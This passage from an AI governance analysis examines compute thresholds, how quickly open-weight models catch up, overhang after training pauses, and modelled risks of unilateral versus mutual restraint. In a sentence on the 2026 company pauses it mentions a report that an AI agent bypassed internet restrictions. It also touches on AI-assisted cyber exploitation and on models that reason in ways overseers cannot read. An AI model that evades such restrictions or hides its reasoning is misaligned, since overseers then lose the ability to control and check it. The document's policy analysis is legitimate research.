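These estimates range from about three to ten months and differ on the trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slight widening on the general index, and the forum post finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. All of them are backward-looking, because they give the age of the closed models that today's open models match. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict when open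 models will match these jumps.

Even ten months is much less than the 2.1 years in the first row of the table. Open-weight developers have large clusters, and a single developer that publishes its weights supplies everybody else. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that published models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. So a small group may already have a capability while it is still far from being able to train a model at the compute limit. A government that wants to slow diffusion has to consider decisions to publish weights as carefully as the size of training runs.

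The data so far offer little support for the prediction that cheap models will converge on the best ones. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap between open-weight models and the best models grew from about 7 points to 8 between October 2025 and May 2026. But open-weight developers have also been increasing their budgets, so this comparison only indirectly tests what happens to developers whose spending stays modest.

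### What a delay can buy

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. During this period, governments can restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. Companies can repair software with better AI than the attackers will have, since the performance effect keeps the largest developers ahead. These developers also have more inference compute, so they can run many more copies of a model for defence even when their model is no better.

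There are signs that this is happening in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that disclosures of software flaws had spiked after the arrival of Claude Mythos, which suggests that people are using AI to find flaws at scale. Software makers can fix these flaws once they have been disclosed.

Others, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reply that open-weight models catch up so fast that restricting access to the strongest systems achieves little. Uren wrote this in the week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. As he reads them, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine these capabilities to benign users.

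The value of a few months' delay depends on when defenders start work. Suppose that a capability spreads L months after its discovery, that defenders begin s months after the discovery, and that they need D months to build and install a defence. People are then exposed for s + D − L months, or not at all if that number is negative. If L = 6, D = 8 and defenders begin at once, exposure lasts two months, and a compute policy that lengthens the lag before the capability spreads by two months removes it. If they begin after five months, exposure lasts seven. If they wait until the capability has spread, so that s equals L, exposure lasts eight months however long the lag was. The objection is therefore correct if nobody prepares, but a call to prepare can make a short delay valuable by getting defenders to start earlier.

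Installing a defence can take longer than finding it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Delivering updates faster would shorten D in the arithmetic above, and for software it may be a cheaper way to reduce exposure than lengthening L.

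Defenders can do little with the time for some capabilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Using AI for defence can also require access to private networks or messages, which people may reasonably refuse. And if the danger is that developers cannot control the model itself, a stronger model of the same kind may not protect against it. In these cases, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to prevent the capability from spreading, or even from being developed.

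The effect also depends on whom the limit holds back. A limit on followers, such as an export control, lengthens the critical period and leaves the leaders free to build stronger defensive models. A cap that holds the leaders back delays the discovery itself, but followers keep approaching the same cap, and by the time they reach it the defenders may have no better model than the attackers. A government therefore has a reason to prefer the limit on followers if it expects AI-based defence to work, and more reason to delay discovery if it expects that defence to fail.

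### Dangerous models that never needed much compute

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a model that was always below the limit. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could perform that many operations in three days. That is about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and a thousandth of the special threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order.

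AlphaFold is very useful for research, but Pilz and colleagues think similar tools, such as models that predict how a pathogen interacts with its host, could help someone develop a biological weapon. A compute threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary science. Controls on sensitive data, laboratory equipment and DNA orders make more sense for this kind of risk. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. If they are wrong, limits on training compute lose their main advantage, which is affecting only a few developers.

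### What inference compute does to a training threshold

A training threshold also relies on training compute being a rough guide to how capable a model will be in use. This is becoming less true because developers now improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes two ways developers might use this extra compute. They can use it when customers run the model, or inside the company to produce training material for the next one.

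#### Inference at deployment

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. He cites research in which ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the pre-training compute. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so under that range the model would perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. The lower figure is just under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the upper figure is 100 times the threshold, but the model would count as a 10^24 FLOP model under the law in both cases.

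Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point, because performance often levels off after inference compute has grown a few hundredfold or thousandfold. Raising that plateau takes research. Before the plateau, the gains can be large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of GPT-5.3 Codex. Raising the model's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the offensive cyber tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long they take a human expert, with no change in training compute.

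Using this much inference compute has some benefits for safety. If each task takes 100 times the compute, a developer's chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day a new model is ready, so the effect on the world is more gradual. Ord also expects stolen or published weights to become less valuable for large-scale use, since whoever runs the model still has to pay for the inference. But someone who needs only a few very good answers can spend heavily on each one, which makes more models good enough for the purpose. Limits on total hardware therefore still constrain harms that require a lot of use, but do much less to prevent harms that could follow from a single answer.

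#### Inference within training

A company might instead have a model work at length on problems, keep the best answers, and train the next model to give answers of that quality without the long work. It can then repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and his main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained network. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network could find alone. After every 25,000 games against itself, the system trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within 72 hours, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best humans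 were in the low 3,000s. The final network still reached 3,055, the level of a professional, without any search, so most of the benefit of inference had become part of the trained model.

When Ord wrote in October 2025, nobody had shown the same kind of improvement with a language model. Many useful tasks have no equivalent of the rules that determine who has won a game of Go, so the process may work only in fields like mathematics and programming. It may also level off after a few rounds.

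A training threshold handles this case better in one respect. Ord notes that the EU AI Act counts inference used in training towards the total, so such a model would probably cross 10^25 FLOP. But the Act's duties for these models begin, on Ord's account, when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could make its internal models much more capable for months while regulators and the public judged progress by the older ones on sale. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

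### Gains from outside the model

Inference is one of several ways to get more from a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" in *Position* for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They divide these into gains from inference, systems and assets.

They present evidence that using more compute at inference can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. A Qwen model with four billion parameters matched o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, using a method that combines many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a better model overall, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both comparisons depend on the benchmarks chosen, so they do not show that the weaker models are equal in general.

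Systems gains come from the software around a model, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and organises its work in steps. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complicated scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. A good scaffold costs little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is known. The model's developer may never have tested the model with that scaffold.

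Asset gains come from things that the developer does not have, such as classified data or a government's specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. At 3x a year, algorithmic progress would take more than six years to give the same gain. They admit that the effect is very hard to estimate for secret assets, which outsiders cannot test. Asset gains also concern relatively few actors, mostly governments.

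Critics can answer that the underlying model still limits what the whole system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier, and AISI's tests support this view. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level rules remain useful and that the strongest combination of model and scaffold may still need a frontier model, but they reply that cheaper models with good scaffolds let more people reach dangerous results.

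If that reply is right, non-model gains strengthen the access effect more than they change who leads. A threshold would become worse at tracking capabilities that are already spreading, but would still be fairly good at identifying the developers most likely to discover new ones.

Frontier training runs may also become harder to link to one large, visible site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models across several data centres, partly because no single site could easily supply enough power. Start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents, but these models have so far done worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Spreading out training does not reduce the number of operations required, and Kryś and colleagues expect the companies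 with the most chips to stay ahead. Distributed training therefore weakens rules based on total compute less than rules based on watching individual buildings.

### Possible repairs and their weaknesses

A regulator could move the threshold. To keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency rises. At 3x a year, the threshold would fall to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^25 after 2.1 years, and the duties would reach smaller and smaller developers. To keep covering only the frontier, the regulator would instead have to raise the threshold, to 5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year if the largest runs grow 5x a year. A single threshold cannot do both, so the regulator has to decide whether it worries more about old capabilities that take less compute each year or new ones that take more. It also has to guess the growth rate.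 If it lowers the threshold by 3x a year while efficiency grows 6x a year, the threshold will be four times too high after two years.

Ord considers keeping the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference. This fits the deployment case well. But many ordinary models now have such training, and an official would have to decide how much of it makes the lower threshold apply, so the rule would lose the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

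Capability tests directly measure what a model can do, rather than inferring it from compute. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, while Ord notes that California could not switch to such a test under the current SB 53. The EU's code of practice for systemic-risk models also requires developers to account for inference compute.

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails today may pass with more tokens or a better scaffold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, and repeat their tests after release as new techniques appear. But they doubt that developers can foresee everything. Providers who build especially capable systems on top of someone else's model could run their own tests, but regulators would struggle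 to identify those few among a very large number of companies.

Testing every model in this way would also be expensive, and training compute remains useful for deciding which ones to test. The models trained with the most compute also benefit from extra inference, and Ord still expects them to be the most capable. If a threshold is used only to select models for testing, one that is somewhat out of date will waste some testing effort or miss some models. That is less serious than relying on the threshold alone to determine which models are safe.

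Governments can also regulate the developer instead of each model. Such a rule could require a company to report on its internal systems before it sells them, and to review a model again when the company offers it with much longer reasoning or a new scaffold. The rule would apply to both of Ord's cases, whatever the FLOP count of any one training run. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, by placing extra duties on developers with high revenue.

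Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into box-ticking, and that a licence requirement could protect established companies from new competitors. Rules on developers also work poorly where no single organisation is responsible, as in a project with many independent contributors. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls how people use them, so any duty to test the model or prepare others for it has to take effect before publication.

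## Does a pause on compute lead to a faster jump later?

A cap on training compute might end because the law behind it expires, a court strikes it down, or a new government repeals it. By then, chips would have improved and piled up, so developers could suddenly train much larger models. Critics of caps fear that several years of progress would then arrive within months, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new system and society little time to adapt. If they are right, a temporary pause could be worse than no pause.

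### What "overhang" means

Critics call this danger a compute overhang, meaning how much developers could quickly scale up training if a restriction ended. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute.

Other people use "overhang" to mean spare hardware that could run a model once it exists. One reader of the AI Impacts analysis guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needs about eight to run. By those estimates, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training finished, whether or not there had been a pause.

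OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of this idea in 2023 as a reason to move fast. He argued that if the smartest AI systems always took up much of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of copies. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that one such system might discover algorithms that let thousands run on the same chips. It adds that Altman undercut his own argument by rushing to build far more hardware.

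There can also be a software overhang, meaning better methods that developers could adopt but have not. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes investment, hardware and software overhangs, and argues that a policy can reduce one only by increasing the others.

### A two-year freeze

AI Impacts argues that a cap on compute leads to a jump only if two conditions are met. First, the cap must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must then be able to return to roughly where they would have been without the cap.

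Suppose a government holds the largest training runs at a constant size for two years, when they would otherwise have grown 5x a year, or 25x in total. If developers catch up fully when the cap ends, training runs jump 25x. If growth only resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, and developers stay two years behind the old trend. If they close half the gap on a log scale, the jump is 5x and they stay one year behind. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between full catch-up and none, but does not say where.

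A ceiling that rises a little each year stores up less:

| Ceiling during the two years | Jump with no catch-up | Jump with half catch-up | Jump with full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 5x | 25x |
| Rises 2x a year | None | 2.5x | 6.25x |

The government can also control how the cap ends. Suppose that after the freeze it raises the cap 10x a year instead of removing it. Training runs then gain on the old trend by only 2x a year, so they take about 4.6 years to catch up and never grow more than tenfold in a year. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow a cap, and prefers a gradual rise, or audits with safety tests, to letting the cap expire.

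Even a 25x jump in compute would add less than two years of ordinary progress, because algorithms would have kept improving during the freeze. Using the earlier slope, the jump would add about 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 14 months of progress at the old pace of nearly 18 points a year. The gain would be larger if developers found methods during the freeze that, like the Transformer, help most at large scale.

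### What decides how far developers catch up

Developers learn from each training run. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though it doesn't know how much better. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. The weaker that model would have been, the less a developer can gain by skipping the sizes in between.

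Progress also enables further progress. Better models bring in revenue and investors, attract researchers, and produce useful data from conversations with users. A cap weakens these effects, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up even less realistic. But a cap on training weakens them less than a ban on selling AI would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would keep their income and might also generate training data for later use. Their engineers could keep making inference cheaper, which would leave the companies better prepared to resume training.

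AI help with research could make the catch-up faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and whose own AI speeds up its research. Without a pause, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. After a 12-month pause at the start, it has four times the compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so the laboratory restarts at twice its old pace and, by Gan's formula, finishes about five months late instead of twelve. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show how a laboratory could make up more than half of the lost time without any sudden jump.

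A developer can use only the chips it can get, and building more capacity takes time. Epoch AI estimated how long companies wait between planning an expansion and using it:

| What the company needs | Approximate investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to buy | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
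| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a project takes. But the AI company xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, and Epoch AI thinks that enough money and political will could shorten other projects too.

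These delays limit a jump only if developers have not already installed the hardware. Under a cap that applies to training alone, they may keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch those chips to training when the cap ends. Epoch AI estimated, using figures up to mid-2025, that the value of OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would grow 4.8x during a two-year cap. If performance per dollar also doubled, the company would have nearly ten times its old computing power. If it gave the same share of that compute to its largest run, the jump would be almost 10x, or about 70% of the full 25x catch-up on a logarithmic scale. A 25x jump would require 2.6 times the old share. If the cap instead discouraged companies from building data centres, they would have to build them afterwards, which would spread the increase over several years.

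### Evidence from other technologies

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. The group sought cases in which something external stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress then sped up because of the better input.

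The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and no one set a new record until 1947. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even then, speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed.

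The graph of optical cable capacity looked most like an overhang, but that pause came from a technical problem. The next generation needed three simultaneous changes before it would work. AI Impacts also considered Prohibition in the United States but could not find usable data on the cost of making alcohol. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* raised the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. But the navies of the other great powers did not follow the same pattern, and a navy's size depends more on the international situation than on technology.

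AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. For example, scientists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than before the pause. Investors and skilled people may leave a field during a ban and be slow to return. The input may also improve more slowly, because the ban removes one of its main sources of demand.

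These reasons apply unevenly to a cap on AI training. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order shows that an American compute rule can end abruptly, although that order was not a cap. Demand for chips would probably hold up under a cap, because inference already uses most AI compute. A related objection, from a reader's comment at AI Impacts, is that research is the bottleneck in many technologies, while in AI it may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The search therefore gives a reason to doubt that pauses normally lead to jumps, but it found too few true bans followed by full repeal to show much about a cap on AI training.

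The pauses AI companies announced in 2026 do not test this either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in some reinforcement learning for its latest models. It also describes a hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused training in higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company made resuming conditional on additional safeguards.

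These companies kept their chips, chose when to resume, and could keep planning larger runs. No rule restricted their competitors. At 5x a year, training compute grows by only about 6% in two weeks, so nobody could distinguish catching up from ordinary differences between models. A real test would need a cap that bound several developers for years and then ended.

### How dangerous a jump would be

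A faster pace does not always increase total risk. Gan's model separates the danger of operating an AI system, which builds up each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. In its scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory would later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. Starting the pause after month 12.8 would increase the probability, because the laboratory would spend the year operating a system that was already dangerous.

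This result assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous however fast it happens, which critics of pauses deny. If people need time between models to notice and correct problems, the same advance is more dangerous when it happens quickly, and a pause followed by rapid catch-up could do harm.

The objection is strongest against a long pause during which compute keeps growing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The United States and China would agree to pause software improvements while continuing to build chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's own forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which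 AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the added compute would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Those times depend heavily on the estimate that a tenfold increase in research compute raises research speed fivefold. In Gan's model, it raises research speed only about 3.2-fold, so a year of research would take about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040. That is still much faster than with no pause, but five weeks might leave time for a response that two weeks would not.

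The growing stock of chips also makes the deal harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example, with invented parameters, of a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. If the country broke the deal at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years of compute growth it would need only 5.7 months. Plan A tries to deter cheating by placing each side's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

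How much this concern matters depends on what would happen without a pause. Forethought points out that a faster intelligence explosion adds little risk in the view of someone who already expects an uncontrolled one to be almost certainly fatal. A pause is much more worrying for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, because the accumulated chips could end that shortage.

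### Early and late slowdowns

A slowdown can begin well before AI becomes dangerous or only when danger is close. AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project both argue that extra time is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and use capable AI to help. Policymakers will also better understand what they are dealing with.

The degree of catch-up also affects this choice. Suppose that dangerous capability needs 1,000 times today's training compute. If compute grows 5x a year, developers reach that level in 4.3 years. If growth merely resumes after a two-year freeze, they reach it in 6.3 years, whether the freeze begins now or in year four. With full catch-up, a freeze that begins now causes no delay, because developers return to the original trend well before they reach the dangerous level. A freeze that begins in year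 four still delays them by 1.7 years, but when it ends, they jump from 625 to 15,625 times today's compute and pass the dangerous level at once. A gradual exit is therefore much more important for a late freeze than for an early one.

There are practical reasons to begin earlier. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might not agree that the time has come until developers have passed even more dangerous milestones. Early limits would set a precedent and give officials practice. An earlier slowdown could also give companies time to improve their security before they build anything more dangerous that could be stolen, but it may use up some of the country's lead over its rivals.

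The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin aggressive measures immediately, but all favour trying moderate ones now.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* supports a pause at about the point when AI can automate software engineering. In its basic scenario, a 12-month pause starting then, with the freed compute going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting does slightly better if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. In that case, the best start is 9.2 months later, with a 27% probability of catastrophe compared with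 30% for an immediate pause. Because the model starts when AI can automate software engineering, these figures do not show that a pause today would be better than one at that point.

### Limiting chips instead of training

A limit on chip production avoids much of the problem because developers have no growing stock of chips to start using when the limit ends. AI Impacts notes that the overhang objection does not apply to policies that make compute more expensive. After a production limit ends, manufacturers still have to make the chips, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. But the limit does not affect chips that companies already own, and investors may have money ready to spend when it ends.

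A government that expects its policy to end abruptly therefore has a strong reason to limit chip production, or to use a training cap that rises every year. A government that can keep a training cap in place and relax it slowly has less need to restrict chips that have other uses.

Forethought's alternative to Plan A would ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. One danger is that software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Another is that developers with less compute might need to rely sooner on efficient models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read, which may be less safe than large models that reason in readable text.

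Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards holding back hardware first, because that choice is easier to reverse. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If governments instead let chips accumulate and then found they could not enforce the pause, they would have to persuade owners to destroy data centres and factories.

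## Restraint when a rival keeps advancing

A government can limit the compute of developers within its borders, but developers elsewhere can carry on. Many critics conclude that a country that slows its own AI gives the lead to a rival. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument. President Trump shares this view. He dismissed calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen).

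The objection is about unilateral restraint, where one country holds back and its rival does not. Under mutual restraint, neither country gains on the other as long as both comply. A country that restrains itself alone needs to know how long its lead will last, while two countries that agree to stop need to know whether each could react in time if the other cheated.

The AI Futures Project defends limited unilateral restraint. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American algorithms and on training on American models' answers. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. A slowdown would also leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal while American companies improved their security.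 The group concedes that a domestic slowdown would gain at most about a year if China did not follow, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

People disagree about how much losing the lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should count for more than factories, energy or alliances. If a lead of a few months brings little power, a country gives up little by holding back alone.

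### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Gan, models a leading country and a follower. Gan calibrated the model to a scenario and took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The inputs are not estimates of what real countries can do or of how dangerous AI is. The results help show which quantities matter and in what direction.

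The leader's capability, F, runs from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms human scientists in every field). It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the leader's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. Productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Gan sets ε to ½, so cutting the research share from 50% to 5% slows progress to nearly a third of its previous pace. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second.

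The follower's capability, F_B, rises at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B).

The follower's own research obeys the same law as the leader's, but at a lower level. Through diffusion, the second term, the follower also gains a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead and fades as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. Suppose that the gap is 100 points when the leader halts, and that the follower gains 13.3 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But with half the gap left, diffusion adds only about 6.6 points a month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own 3.4. If own research stays constant, the catch-up time is

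T = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. In this example u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, so T is 12 months.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. In Gan's full model, where the follower's own research also speeds up, these figures imply that the follower initially draws 81% of its progress from diffusion. With the simpler formula, a four-month lead would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead a share of 58%.

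A follower with more chips catches up much sooner. In the main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind and had nothing to copy. It would progress faster than the leader did because compute has grown in the meantime.

The 1.7% figure may be too low for China. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the compute used to train GPT-5. If the same ratio held for research compute, the follower's own research would run at about 30% of the leader's pace, compared with 13% in the main example. In the nearest case Gan tested, at 27%, the catch-up time is 9.1 months. One pair of models is weak evidence about two countries, but it suggests that a catch-up time of 12 months could be optimistic.

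A leader that slows down without halting stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main example, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader close to the 0.86% minimum keeps its lead but has almost no time to react.

### Why some domestic rules raise global risk

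Gan also tests several domestic rules while the follower races at full speed. Most resemble proposals from the AI Futures Project. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving their models. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% monthly chance of existential catastrophe, with independent assessors judging each company.

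The table gives the probability of catastrophe from either country in Gan's scenario. The first column of results assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against the other's programme. The second assumes that both programmes run to completion.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both programmes finish |
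|---|---|---|
| None: both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

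Without a follower, the ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models would cut it to 68%. With a racing follower, both policies raise the global risk shown in the first column. They slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where systems are most dangerous, and the follower almost catches up during that delay. The world then has two highly capable programmes running at once, and in the scenario the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The follower adds 47 percentage points to the total risk under the ceiling, compared with 13 in the race. A limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

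This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable late. The group could reply that it would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, whereas Gan's rules and follower do not respond to each other. The result also depends on the first column's assumption, because if both programmes run to completion, the ceiling changes nothing and the rule on older models helps slightly. A government that does not expect its own success to end the danger from abroad therefore has less reason to fear these rules, but it should also expect less from any unilateral measure.

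Safety research accounts for much of the risk reduction in this table. The pause that puts compute into safety research cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, while the pause that uses it to serve customers cuts the risk only to 71%. Moving compute from customers to safety brings the risk to 57% without reducing the leader's lead. The best steady slowdown without extra safety spending also brings it to 57%. A government that believes slowing down would hand over the lead would therefore find the safety requirement easier to accept.

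### The response window

In Gan's scenario, a mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk to 27%, barely better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake, while a mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures again assume that the first arrival ends the danger. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

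Each country could gain by advancing in secret while the other waits, so an agreement needs inspections and a credible response. The response window is the time a country has to respond to the other's secret advance before it loses its position. When the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart development.

This window shrinks as compute accumulates during the pause. In the main example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme would therefore be in time at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it.

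### When cooperation stops being supportable

Gan works out how much monitoring this requires by giving each outcome a payoff. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. With a probability p of being caught in time, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p,

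which is no better than complying if p is at least 32%.

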